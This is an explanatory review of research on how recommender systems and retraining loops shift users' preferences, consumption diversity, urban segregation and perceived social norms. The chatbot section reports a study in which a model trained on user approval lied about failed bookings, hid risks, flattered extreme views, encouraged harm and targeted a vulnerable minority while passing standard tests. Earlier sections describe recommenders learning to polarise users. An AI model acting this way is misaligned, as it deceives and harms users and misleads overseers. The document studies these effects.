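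Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its future data by preventing crashes. They become a problem when the designer wanted the system to get better at predicting people, but it made people easier to predict instead.

In this literature, a system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour would raise its score. This does not imply that the system intends anything. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn the behaviour given unlimited experience, and hidden if it would not.

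### Why the planning horizon matters

Whether training reveals the incentive depends largely on how many future rewards count. Recommenders that plan ahead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to increase its total reward:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, such as a click, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next click counts.

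Suppose a reader clicks on 40 per cent of the left-wing articles she sees and 10 per cent of the right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys her and raises her chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Showing her a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks now but can add 0.05 at every later step. A system with γ = 0 ignores later clicks, so over 30 articles it shows her only left-wing ones and gets 12 clicks. A system that plans over all 30 shows seven right-wing articles first and then 23 left-wing ones, which brings 0.7 + 17.25, or about 18 clicks. Starting with a right-wing article is worthwhile once the system plans over more than seven articles or, in an endless series, once γ exceeds 6/7.

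This example simplifies a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call the behaviour user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's later preferences.

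Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, with 30 recommendations each. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned to test the user's reactions first, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, and then use the second half of the recommendations for articles from the user's own side. It did not change the centrist's preferences, because opposing articles could not polarise that user. It applied the same strategy to users who were not in the training set.

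The simulated users became more partisan because Kasirzadeh and Evans had built that reaction into the simulation. Tampering brought little extra reward, since a crude alternative that chose sources at random for ten steps and then kept to the most successful one earned a similar total. Yet training led to tampering every time. The simulation shows that an ordinary method will find such a strategy where one exists, but not that real readers can be polarised so reliably.

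### Short horizons and outer loops

Krueger and colleagues show how limiting the system to the next click can fail as a remedy. They used a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, so an agent that counts only the present round should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary training almost never did.

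The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that had happened to cooperate earlier now had higher scores, so the outer loop copied them. In large populations, cooperation often became common even though each agent's own training still counted only the present round. In a toy news recommender, the same kind of selection improved accuracy faster and changed users' interests more. Rotating the agents among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own past moves, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

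Recommender companies have outer loops too. At YouTube, the agents that Wang and colleagues describe test changes on live users and judge them by long-term measures. Even if each ranking model predicted only the response to the next video, a change that made users easier to retain could win a trial if the effect appeared before the trial ended. This follows from how selection works, but neither paper tests it on real users.

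### Penalising shifts in preference

Since any recommender will influence people somehow, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies estimate the influence before release. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then judge the value of the items users choose by three sets of preferences: those users have at that moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

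A company can add the second and third values to its objective, which penalises a system for satisfying only the preferences it has itself produced. Carroll and colleagues compared four recommenders on simulated users:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
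| Many steps, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Many steps, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but with items that users would have rated as worthless by their original preferences. Planning ahead produced the smallest shifts once a penalty was added, because a system also has to look ahead to avoid changing someone's preferences later. This penalised system's engagement was only about 8 per cent below that of the ordinary one-step system. A penalised recommender trained on the predictive model rather than the simulated users did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52.

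The penalised systems were trained on the same measures the table uses, so their high sums are not surprising. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. In it, users drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and some preferences made their choices more predictable. The penalty has a problem in principle too, because it discourages changes that people would welcome, such as discovering a kind of music they come to love. The mathematics does not determine which shifts are acceptable, so someone has to decide.

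The first row of the table is the most relevant to norms. The one-step system had no incentive to change anyone, but it moved users a shorter distance in the same direction as the planning system. It showed people what they were likely to choose, and their preferences shifted toward what they saw. The school photographs spread in the same way, without the recommender planning it. Hiding the incentive from a system removes the reward for changing people, but the system may still change them as a side effect.

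### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A short horizon gives even less protection when the reward is a person's immediate approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They updated the chatbot after each round of conversations, and no conversation had more than two turns.

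The chatbot had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users asked for advice about a risky step, it left out the dangers, because those who took the step gave better ratings afterwards.
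- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave everyone else ordinary advice. A company that checked average behaviour would have seen very little wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

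Neither remedy that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harm but improved the test results, which could give false reassurance. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The vulnerable users were easy to identify because the researchers had asked for descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom come with such descriptions. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings are not typical of real ones, but argue that a small minority of users giving such ratings would be enough. The experiment in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable supports this, provided that real conversations contain enough clues to identify that minority.

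### How far ahead deployed recommenders plan

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been one-step systems, but that companies increasingly used reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement. They cite work by YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. Neither paper gives the discount factors or says how many steps ahead these systems plan. Carroll and colleagues add that, at the time, nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

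X's published formula belongs near the one-step end because it adds up predicted responses to a single post. But the company's horizon is longer. It wants users to return, and it can choose among formulas by testing which one retains them best.

The companies hold the best evidence on whether any of this changes people. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and note that platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their recommenders but restrict outside access to the results. Simulations let outsiders vary one factor at a time, but they rely on strong assumptions about how people react. Even with full access to a platform's logs, outsiders could not tell whether the system shifted users' preferences as a strategy or as a side effect. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, they would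 also need to know what the same system would have learned if its recommendations had left people unchanged. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a shorter time horizon can weaken a strategy but will not stop a side effect.

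## What recommenders do to choice when they are retrained again and again

The first simulations of the whole retraining loop used invented users. More recent ones start from records of what real people bought, played or visited. Field experiments on live platforms are rarer.

### Early simulations with invented users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) built an influential early simulation for *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A hundred users with fixed tastes each pick one item at every step, and ten new items arrive each time. A user picks the item with the highest value of

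rank^(−0.8) × expected enjoyment

where rank is the item's place in the list. She will choose the third item over the first only if she expects to enjoy it at least 2.4 times as much.

The researchers compared algorithms trained once, after 50 steps, with algorithms retrained at every step from the tenth onwards. According to the summary in *T-RECS* (2021), a later simulation toolkit, users' choices became more alike than if everyone had received the recommendations that best matched their tastes. More rounds of retraining strengthened the effect. Users did not benefit from this convergence, and those whose choices converged most tended to enjoy their choices less. Users' tastes were fixed, so only their behaviour converged.

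In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if recommendations change a user's interests. They call a loop degenerate when those interests drift without limit from where they began. Interests drifted faster with more accurate models than with models that recommended at random or deliberately tried out uncertain items. Continually adding new items slowed the drift. Their analysis follows a single user, so it cannot show whether interests converge across a population.

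### The diversity paradox

A recommender can widen each person's choices while narrowing those of the population as a whole, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose four customers each buy ten things, including coffee and a favourite tea that no one else buys. A recommender then suggests coffee to all of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer's purchases of tea and coffee | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
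| Gini coefficient for each customer | 0.3 | 0 |
| The shop's sales of each tea | 8 | 5 |
| The shop's sales of coffee | 8 | 20 |
| Gini coefficient for the shop | 0 | 0.3 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income, measures how unevenly a total is divided:

G = (sum of the differences between all pairs) / (2 × n² × average)

Here n is the number of products, and the sum counts each pair twice. For a customer who buys eight teas and two coffees, G = (6 + 6)/(2 × 4 × 5) = 0.3. G is 0 when the amounts are equal and approaches 1 when one product accounts for nearly everything. In the example, each customer's purchases become more even while the shop's sales become more concentrated.

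A person with narrow tastes can have a low individual Gini. Studies of the paradox calculate it over only the products a person has bought, so someone who buys only coffee scores 0, as does someone who divides her purchases evenly among fifty products.

These studies also use the Jaccard index to measure homogenisation, a fall in the variety of choices across a population. The index is the number of products that two people have both bought, divided by the number that at least one of them has bought. Any two customers in the example have bought three products between them, of which only coffee is shared, so their index is 1/3 both before and after the shift towards coffee. The index does not reflect this shift because it is not based on quantities.

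### Simulations based on real purchases

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) tested for the paradox in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, using the purchase histories of 2,191 American Amazon customers. After a six-month initial period, simulated customers shopped for two years on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items, but the simulation determined which items. A customer chose from the recommender's list of 20 products with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose from a mixture of popular products, products they had bought before, and a smaller number of unfamiliar ones. The researchers retrained the recommender every month on the latest four months of data.

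The study compared worlds where customers never used the recommender with worlds where they always did. Reliance on the recommender lowered the average individual Gini by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the algorithm. For most algorithms it also raised the collective Gini, by up to 28 per cent, a combination called the diversity paradox.

Whether retraining made customers more or less alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, a neural model that learns from the network of customers and products, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and the similarity between customers rose by 110 per cent. NeuMF, another neural model and the most accurate of those tested, reduced similarity by up to 33 per cent and left the collective Gini close to its original level.

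Experiments on real platforms have produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment on an online shop in which Lee and Hosanagar found the same paradox, but also studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of what individuals listened to.

In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues returned to the question in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They simulated eight recommenders over two years, using records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At the end, people who relied more on the recommender generally had more even consumption, as before. But within each simulated population, individual consumption became steadily less even from month to month. Populations that relied more on the recommender started out more even but followed the same downward trend. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual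 diversity is illusory.

This conclusion goes too far if it means that the recommender causes the narrowing. The trend appeared at every adoption rate tested, including zero. Simulated people who ignored the recommender took 80 per cent of their options from popular items and their own past choices, so they would probably have narrowed their consumption anyway. Comparing populations at the same date is a better way to find out what a recommender adds, and by that comparison individual consumption became more even.

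With one algorithm, SpectralCF, Last.fm users divided their listening more evenly among artists they already played but discovered hardly any new ones. On Amazon, the same algorithm raised the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 20 to 80 per cent, purchases of coffee increased by 36 per cent, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. Similarity between Amazon customers more than doubled under three of the algorithms. On Last.fm it rose by at most 15 per cent, probably because users had 9,254 artists to choose from and their listening overlapped little to begin with.

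### Restaurants in four American cities

Any number of people can play the same song, but a restaurant has a limited number of tables and people can only go to places within reach. Each diner also changes the mix of people that other diners encounter. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) includes all three factors in its simulation of visits to food venues in the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago metropolitan areas.

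The simulation used six months of GPS data from 2016 and 2017 and included 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago). Equal numbers came from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the local income range. Residents kept their real schedules, which the simulation repeated for about three years. Only where they ate changed. For every food trip, a recommender listed up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, and the resident went to one of them. Once a venue had received one and a half times its usual number of visits, the recommender left it out for the rest of the week.

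The researchers retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits. In a control run, they trained the same algorithm only once. The difference between the two runs is the effect of retraining.

To measure segregation, they calculated how much of the company each person had at these venues came from each quarter of the income range:

S = 2/3 × (sum of the four distances from 1/4)

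An even mix gives 0, and meeting only one income group gives 1. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.27, which is slightly below the average for real visits in Boston. The Boston results were:

| Algorithm | What it ranks venues by | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Unvisited venues, trained once | Unvisited venues, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
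| ItemKNN | Similarity to venues the resident has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | Visits by people with similar habits | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | Where people in general go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| Real visits | | | 0.291 | | |

With weekly retraining, between 21 and 71 per cent of venues lost all their visits from simulated residents across the algorithms and areas, compared with 5 to 30 per cent without it. Retraining therefore caused between 55 and 75 per cent of the loss.

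If a venue gets no visits for four months, it drops out of the training data and the recommender can no longer suggest it. These residents go only where the recommender sends them, so they cannot bring it back. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues kept growing throughout the three years, so the loop had not reached a stable point. Losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with, and somewhat greater in poorer neighbourhoods than in richer ones.

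An unvisited venue in this simulation may still be open. The data for each area include between 65,525 and 290,977 other people, whose real visits the researchers left unchanged. A real map would also still show a restaurant after its recommender stopped promoting it.

The most accurate algorithm, UR-POI, made people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they were in reality. It predicts well because people often return to familiar places, but suggesting those places also makes people return more often. About three quarters of the increase came from retraining. In Boston, segregation for people from the poorest neighbourhoods, who were already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

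UserKNN and Markov brought income groups together more than real life does, and retraining strengthened this effect too. But they did it by sending people to the same places, and UserKNN left more venues unvisited than any other algorithm. When residents chose at random from the venues within reach, segregation fell to 0.163 and only 3 per cent of venues went unvisited. Distance and capacity alone therefore cannot explain the results.

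The study does not measure norms, but a recommender that changes who eats where also changes whose behaviour each person sees.

### Promoting less popular venues

Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. It recalculates each venue's score as

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × boost

The boost is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited in the past four months, so less popular venues get a larger boost. The researchers rescale both the old score and the boost to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a busy restaurant has an old score of 1 and a boost of 0, while a quiet one has an old score of 0.4 and a boost of 1. The busy restaurant leads 0.65 to 0.61 when λ is 0.35, but the quiet one leads 0.64 to 0.60 when λ is 0.40.

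For each algorithm in Boston, the researchers chose the strongest tested setting that reduced its accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. The share of unvisited venues fell by 54 to 75 per cent. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 per cent under three algorithms and rose by 1 per cent under Markov. Under UR-POI, people were still 13 per cent more segregated than in reality, down from 21 per cent.

People might dislike being sent to places where few others share their background, so the researchers calculated the share of each person's venues where at least half of the other visitors came from that person's income group. This share fell by 8 per cent under ItemKNN and rose slightly under the other three algorithms.

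A personalised remedy had much less effect. It recommended less popular venues to each resident in the same proportion as they had visited them in the past. That proportion was small for nearly everyone, so the remedy preserved the pattern it was supposed to correct, and the share of unvisited venues changed by between −9 and +1 per cent.

### How simulated people respond to suggestions

All of these results depend on the assumptions about people built into the simulations. In both papers by Barlacchi and colleagues, people follow the recommender with a fixed probability, whatever it suggests. In the main simulation by Weng and colleagues, residents follow it on every trip. The simulated people never get tired of a restaurant or stop trusting a recommender that keeps making similar suggestions. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 model also leaves out sensitivity to price,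 loyalty to brands and the wish to try something new.

These assumptions probably make the loop look stronger than it is. When Weng and colleagues reduced the adoption rate in Boston to between 25 and 75 per cent, fewer venues went unvisited, but the four algorithms ranked the same by segregation at every rate. The simulations are therefore more reliable for comparing algorithms than for forecasting how many restaurants will lose their customers.

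The simulations also leave out most of the ways people influence each other. Some simulated shoppers favour popular products, but none recommends a restaurant to a friend or expects a colleague to have tried it.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied real users in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers followed 100,000 users who got the boost and 100,000 from the control group during the campaign, which lasted about a week, and for eight weeks afterwards.

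The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 per cent more overall. The difference in overall use disappeared after the sixth week. Eight weeks after the campaign, night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

In the treatment group, 18 per cent received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in night use between the groups, they nearly doubled it among the people who received one because of the boost. That is a very large effect for a single clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

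Luo and colleagues attribute it to what the recommender learned. They argue that before the campaign, the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them. These users had few chances to reveal their interest, so ordinary retraining did not correct the poor match between users and videos. On this account, the match improved because users watched the reminders and the recommender learned from this new data. It then kept showing them related videos after the campaign had ended.

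The feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. For eight weeks after the campaign, games, anime and sport made up a larger share of recommendations to the treatment group, while news, cars and books made up a smaller one. The categories that gained tended to be those that people with a strong interest in celebrities were already seeing. Users also watched a higher proportion of the videos in their feeds, in almost every category. They did not watch more live broadcasts, which the campaign's change to the feed did not affect, so it is less likely that they had become more attached to the platform in general.

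The researchers inferred from the model's recommendations that it had changed. If their explanation is right, users with a moderate amount of celebrity content in their earlier feeds should show the largest change. They did, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Another possibility is that staying up later changed the feed, because the platform uses the time of day in its scores.

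If the explanation is right, the match improved only in that the recommender became better at choosing videos people would watch. The campaign was supposed to get them to put their phones down. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or wellbeing. They suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover hidden tastes, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the original campaign's purpose.

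### Why the usual tests miss these effects

Platforms commonly choose between algorithms with an offline test, which trains each one on older records and checks how well it predicts newer ones. The accuracy figures for Boston come from such a test. An algorithm scores well if the venue a person visited appears near the top of its list. Because the visits have already happened, the algorithm's suggestions cannot change where people go or take customers away from any restaurant.

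In all four areas, a platform that relied on this test would have chosen the most segregating algorithm. It would also have rejected the boost for less popular venues, because the test measures the loss of accuracy but none of the benefits. It would have rejected a switch from UR-POI to ItemKNN for the same reason, although the switch lowers accuracy by only 4 to 5 per cent and reduces both segregation and the number of unvisited venues.

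The test has another weakness if the records come from a platform that already uses a recommender. Chaney and colleagues point out that such records favour new algorithms that resemble the old one, since the old one influenced the choices the new ones have to predict.

An A/B test avoids these problems because its recommendations reach real users and can change what they do. But such tests are often short. A one-week test of the sleep reminders would have shown that viewing rose, but not that the rise continued for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

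The two groups in such a test are connected through the recommender as well as through posts and conversation. The platform trains the recommender on data from all users, so data from the treatment group can alter the control group's feeds. This makes the measured difference too small. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds, although they expect the error to be limited because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that in complex social systems no control group can be fully isolated from the treatment group's behaviour.

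Some effects also appear only when nearly everyone uses the new algorithm. If a platform tests it on a tenth of a city's residents, the other nine tenths will keep visiting the restaurants it rarely recommends, so those restaurants will stay open and remain in the training data throughout the test. Weng and colleagues could measure the loss because they simulated the same city twice, once with retraining and once without, which no platform can do with a real city.

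## How ranked feeds change what people believe others approve of

Social media recommenders mostly show users other people's behaviour. Users rarely survey one another, so they judge what is common and acceptable from the posts they see and the reactions those posts get.

### Learning a norm from a sample

Suppose that 16 per cent of the posts in a user's network are IME content, meaning posts about one's own or an opposing group that use moral or emotional language. The recommender predicts more replies and shares for these posts, so they make up 30 per cent of what it shows her. To produce this skew, the ranking only has to make an IME post 2.25 times as likely to appear as any other post:

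(0.16 × 2.25) / (0.16 × 2.25 + 0.84) = 0.30

If she treats her feed as a fair sample, she will conclude that about 30 per cent of posts in her network are like this. Scrolling for longer will only make her more certain of the wrong figure. The typical error due to chance falls from about 6.5 percentage points after 50 posts to about 1.5 after 1,000, but her estimate still centres on 30 per cent. To correct it, she would have to know the factor of 2.25, which the platform may never have calculated.

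The error matters if people act on thresholds. Suppose a user would start writing such posts once she believed they made up a quarter of the total. If the feed makes her believe this, she will start, even though they make up less than a quarter of posts across the network.

Even the true figure of 16 per cent could mislead her about how many people write IME posts. In a hypothetical network of 100 members, 98 write one ordinary post a day and two write ten IME posts each. IME content then makes up 20 of 118 posts, or 17 per cent, but only 2 per cent of members write it. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, reproduces this skew in full because it gives more space to people who post more often. The 2 per cent is a better guide to the group's social norms, because those depend on what members do and expect.

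How often people do something is also weak evidence that others approve of it. Users who see a feed full of insults may infer that people often insult each other, but they can judge from the replies whether anyone minds. A ranking that shows users more insults and more replies objecting to them could make insults seem more common but less acceptable.

### Biases in what people learn from others

*Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) describes people's bias towards information that is prestigious, concerns their own group, or is moral or emotional, which it abbreviates as PRIME information. A recommender trained on engagement picks up this bias and shows people more PRIME information, which gives them more of it to learn from.

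People use attention to learn about their group, but ranked feeds use that same attention to keep them on the platform. Brady and colleagues call this mismatch functional misalignment and expect it to cause conflict, misperceptions of other people and the spread of misinformation. They suggest that platforms diversify feeds within limits and tell users more about what the algorithm amplifies.

Their paper presents a framework based on earlier findings. The preprint *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tests the framework's main steps in four studies with 7,295 participants in total. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. They used a simulated social media site, where they could control the ranking and knew how common each kind of post was.

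When the site ranked posts by engagement, political IME content became overrepresented in participants' feeds. Participants then overestimated how common it was to post such content, and this perceived norm statistically accounted for a stronger intention to post it themselves. The evidence that ranking changed perceptions is stronger than the evidence that those perceptions changed intentions, because the researchers controlled the feeds but could not assign beliefs. Someone already inclined to post IME content may also be more likely to think that others do. Intending to post on a simulated site also carries none of the social risks of a real post, which can lose someone friends.

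### What a bridging algorithm does

One remedy the researchers tested was a bridging algorithm, which favours posts that people in different groups like. Suppose 60 per cent of left-wing readers and 2 per cent of right-wing readers would like an attack on one party, while 25 and 20 per cent would like a post about a local hospital. If the two groups are the same size, the attack averages 31 per cent and the hospital post 22.5 per cent, so ranking by predicted likes puts the attack first. A simple bridging rule scores each post by the lower of its two figures, so the hospital post ranks first with a score of 20, against 2 for the attack.

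*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests bridging algorithms for platforms meant for political discussion, because they would make moderate voices more visible and show where opinions overlap. In the four studies, the bridging algorithm reduced IME content in feeds, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was.

This follows from the rule, which demotes posts that only one side likes, regardless of how many people write them. If a bridging feed showed 5 per cent IME content in a network where the true share was 16 per cent, a user who took the feed as representative would think the network calmer than it was. Even a feed that succeeds in showing what people agree on, as bridging is designed to do, can be a poor sample of what they say.

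### Three feeds on Bluesky

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds and read every public post, so the researchers could write the algorithms themselves and compare what participants believed about the platform with what its users posted.

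They enrolled 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The engagement-based feed favoured posts that were popular on Bluesky and similar to those the user had engaged with before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement-based ranking but changed the order of political posts. It lowered toxic posts and posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and it raised constructive ones.

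The researchers used Google's definition of toxic, which covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The third feed was originally meant to take at least a quarter of its political posts from the other side. The researchers dropped this quota after a referee questioned it, according to the peer review file that *Nature* published with the paper. They argue there that a bridging algorithm needs a platform with enough posts from both sides, whereas Bluesky leans left, and that exposure to opponents can increase hostility. Showing people that their own side is less extreme than it looks might work better. They also stopped calling this feed "representative", because referees pointed out that posts selected for being popular, civil and constructive do not represent everything people post.

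Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes William Brady, who led the study, as saying that the team did not make "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The formula does not quite fit this description, because it penalises toxic political posts whoever writes them. A referee objected that such a feed would reduce IME content almost automatically. The researchers replied that moral and emotional posts, such as a remorseful apology or a call to collective action, need not be toxic, so the experiment could show how closely moral and emotional content is connected to toxicity.

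### What participants saw

Almost 16 per cent of Bluesky posts contained IME content during the experiment, according to Kellogg Insight. Nearly a quarter used political language and 6 per cent were toxic. The chronological feed closely matched the platform as a whole, while the engagement-based feed contained much more IME content.

Moral outrage and political content rose most compared with the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an increase of roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3 per cent for political posts alone after the election, so the higher figure probably describes outrage. Milli and colleagues had found a similar skew on Twitter, where ranked tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than chronological ones.

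The researchers used software to label the posts and checked samples by hand. The software agreed with human coders on 82 per cent of posts for moral content, 76 per cent for emotional content and 62 per cent for content about groups. The researchers then replaced the classifier for group content with a language model that reached 80 per cent agreement. With the new labels, the engagement-based feed appeared to amplify group content more than it had in their first analysis.

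Much of the toxicity came from accounts that participants did not follow. At its peak, 15.8 per cent of posts from these accounts were toxic, compared with 10.0 per cent of posts from accounts they did follow. Participants had chosen their own networks, but the feed also showed them posts from outside those networks that were popular across the whole platform.

The diversified feed contained fewer toxic, moral, negative and political posts than the engagement-based feed, both before and after the election. It also contained slightly fewer constructive posts, although the researchers had designed it to promote them. In a pilot that simulated the feeds, the diversified feed had raised their share from 0.9 to 2.0 per cent. Brady, Doyle and colleagues suggest two reasons. About a tenth of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based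 feed amplified. The penalty for frequent posting also pushed down some people who write a lot of reasoned commentary, which partly cancelled the formula's promotion of constructive posts.

### Measuring a misperception

The researchers originally planned to ask participants how socially appropriate it is to post content likely to create conflict between political groups. A referee pointed out that some people would answer with their own opinion and others with their guess about everyone else's. The referee also asked how the researchers would recognise a misperception. If the engagement-based feed raised people's estimate of others' approval from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale, but true approval were 85, the feed would have made their estimate more accurate.

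The researchers therefore asked participants two questions every week. The first was how appropriate other people on Bluesky would find it if the participant posted toxic political content. The second was how appropriate the participant found it when other people did so. The researchers treated the average answer to the second question as the true level of approval and compared answers to the first question with it.

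Another referee noticed that participants would have to estimate how common emotional posts were in "your Bluesky social network". People might describe their feeds instead, which the experiment changed by design. The researchers reworded the question to ask about Bluesky as a whole.

### What participants came to believe

The study measured perceived partisan animosity by asking participants how much they thought supporters of each party liked or disliked the other party. As predicted, those with the engagement-based feed perceived more dislike than those with the chronological feed, particularly after the election.

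For political and toxic posts, the results went in the opposite direction. The table gives differences in points on 100-point scales. A dagger marks differences that could plausibly be due to chance (p > 0.05).

| | Engagement-based minus chronological, before election | After election | Diversified minus engagement-based, before election | After election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of political posts | −3.2 | −1.0† | −0.1† | −0.8† |
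| Estimated share of toxic posts | −3.8 | −1.3† | +1.5† | +0.8† |
| Perceived approval of toxic posts by others | −5.2 | −4.8 | +3.4 | +3.1† |
| Own approval of toxic posts | −4.2 | −4.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |

Before the election, people whose feeds contained more political and toxic posts gave lower estimates of how common such posts were on Bluesky. This is the opposite of what happened on the simulated site and of what the skewed-sample example predicts. Brady, Doyle and colleagues score overestimates as positive, and participants overestimated both kinds of post, so the lower scores here mean smaller errors, although the researchers describe the change as a loss of accuracy.

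Those errors were very large in every group. Before the election, participants with the chronological feed overestimated the share of political posts by about 37 percentage points and the share of toxic posts by about 33. Their feed closely matched the platform, so its ranking cannot explain errors this large. People may have relied on Bluesky's reputation, their experience of other sites or the posts they remembered best.

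The topics of the posts may also have contributed. The most common hashtags in the two popularity-based feeds came from Bluesky's art and book communities, while those in the chronological feed were more political. This could have made the popularity-based feeds seem less political than they were, but the researchers did not test whether it did.

### Toxic posts that seemed less acceptable

The effect on perceived approval was larger and lasted through the election. In an analysis that adjusted for how often people logged in, participants with the chronological feed initially overestimated others' approval of toxic posts by about 2 points. Those with the engagement-based feed underestimated it by about 3, and those with the diversified feed were almost exactly right. The difference between the chronological and diversified feeds could be due to chance. Northwestern University quotes Brady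 as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which is the opposite of the result in the study's own figures.

Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that users saw other people object to toxic posts. Such posts often start arguments, and someone who watches an argument may conclude that the community disapproves of the post that started it. Engagement-based ranking also spreads posts that attract rebukes, so such a feed would show people a rule being broken and enforced at the same time. This explanation remains a guess, because the surveys did not include questions about which replies participants had read or what they had made of them.

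People with the diversified feed judged others' approval more accurately than people with the engagement-based feed because they thought others found toxic posts more acceptable. They also approved of such posts more themselves. A platform that corrects misperceptions should expect results like this, because when people overestimate how strongly others disapprove of something, accurate information will weaken their reason to avoid it.

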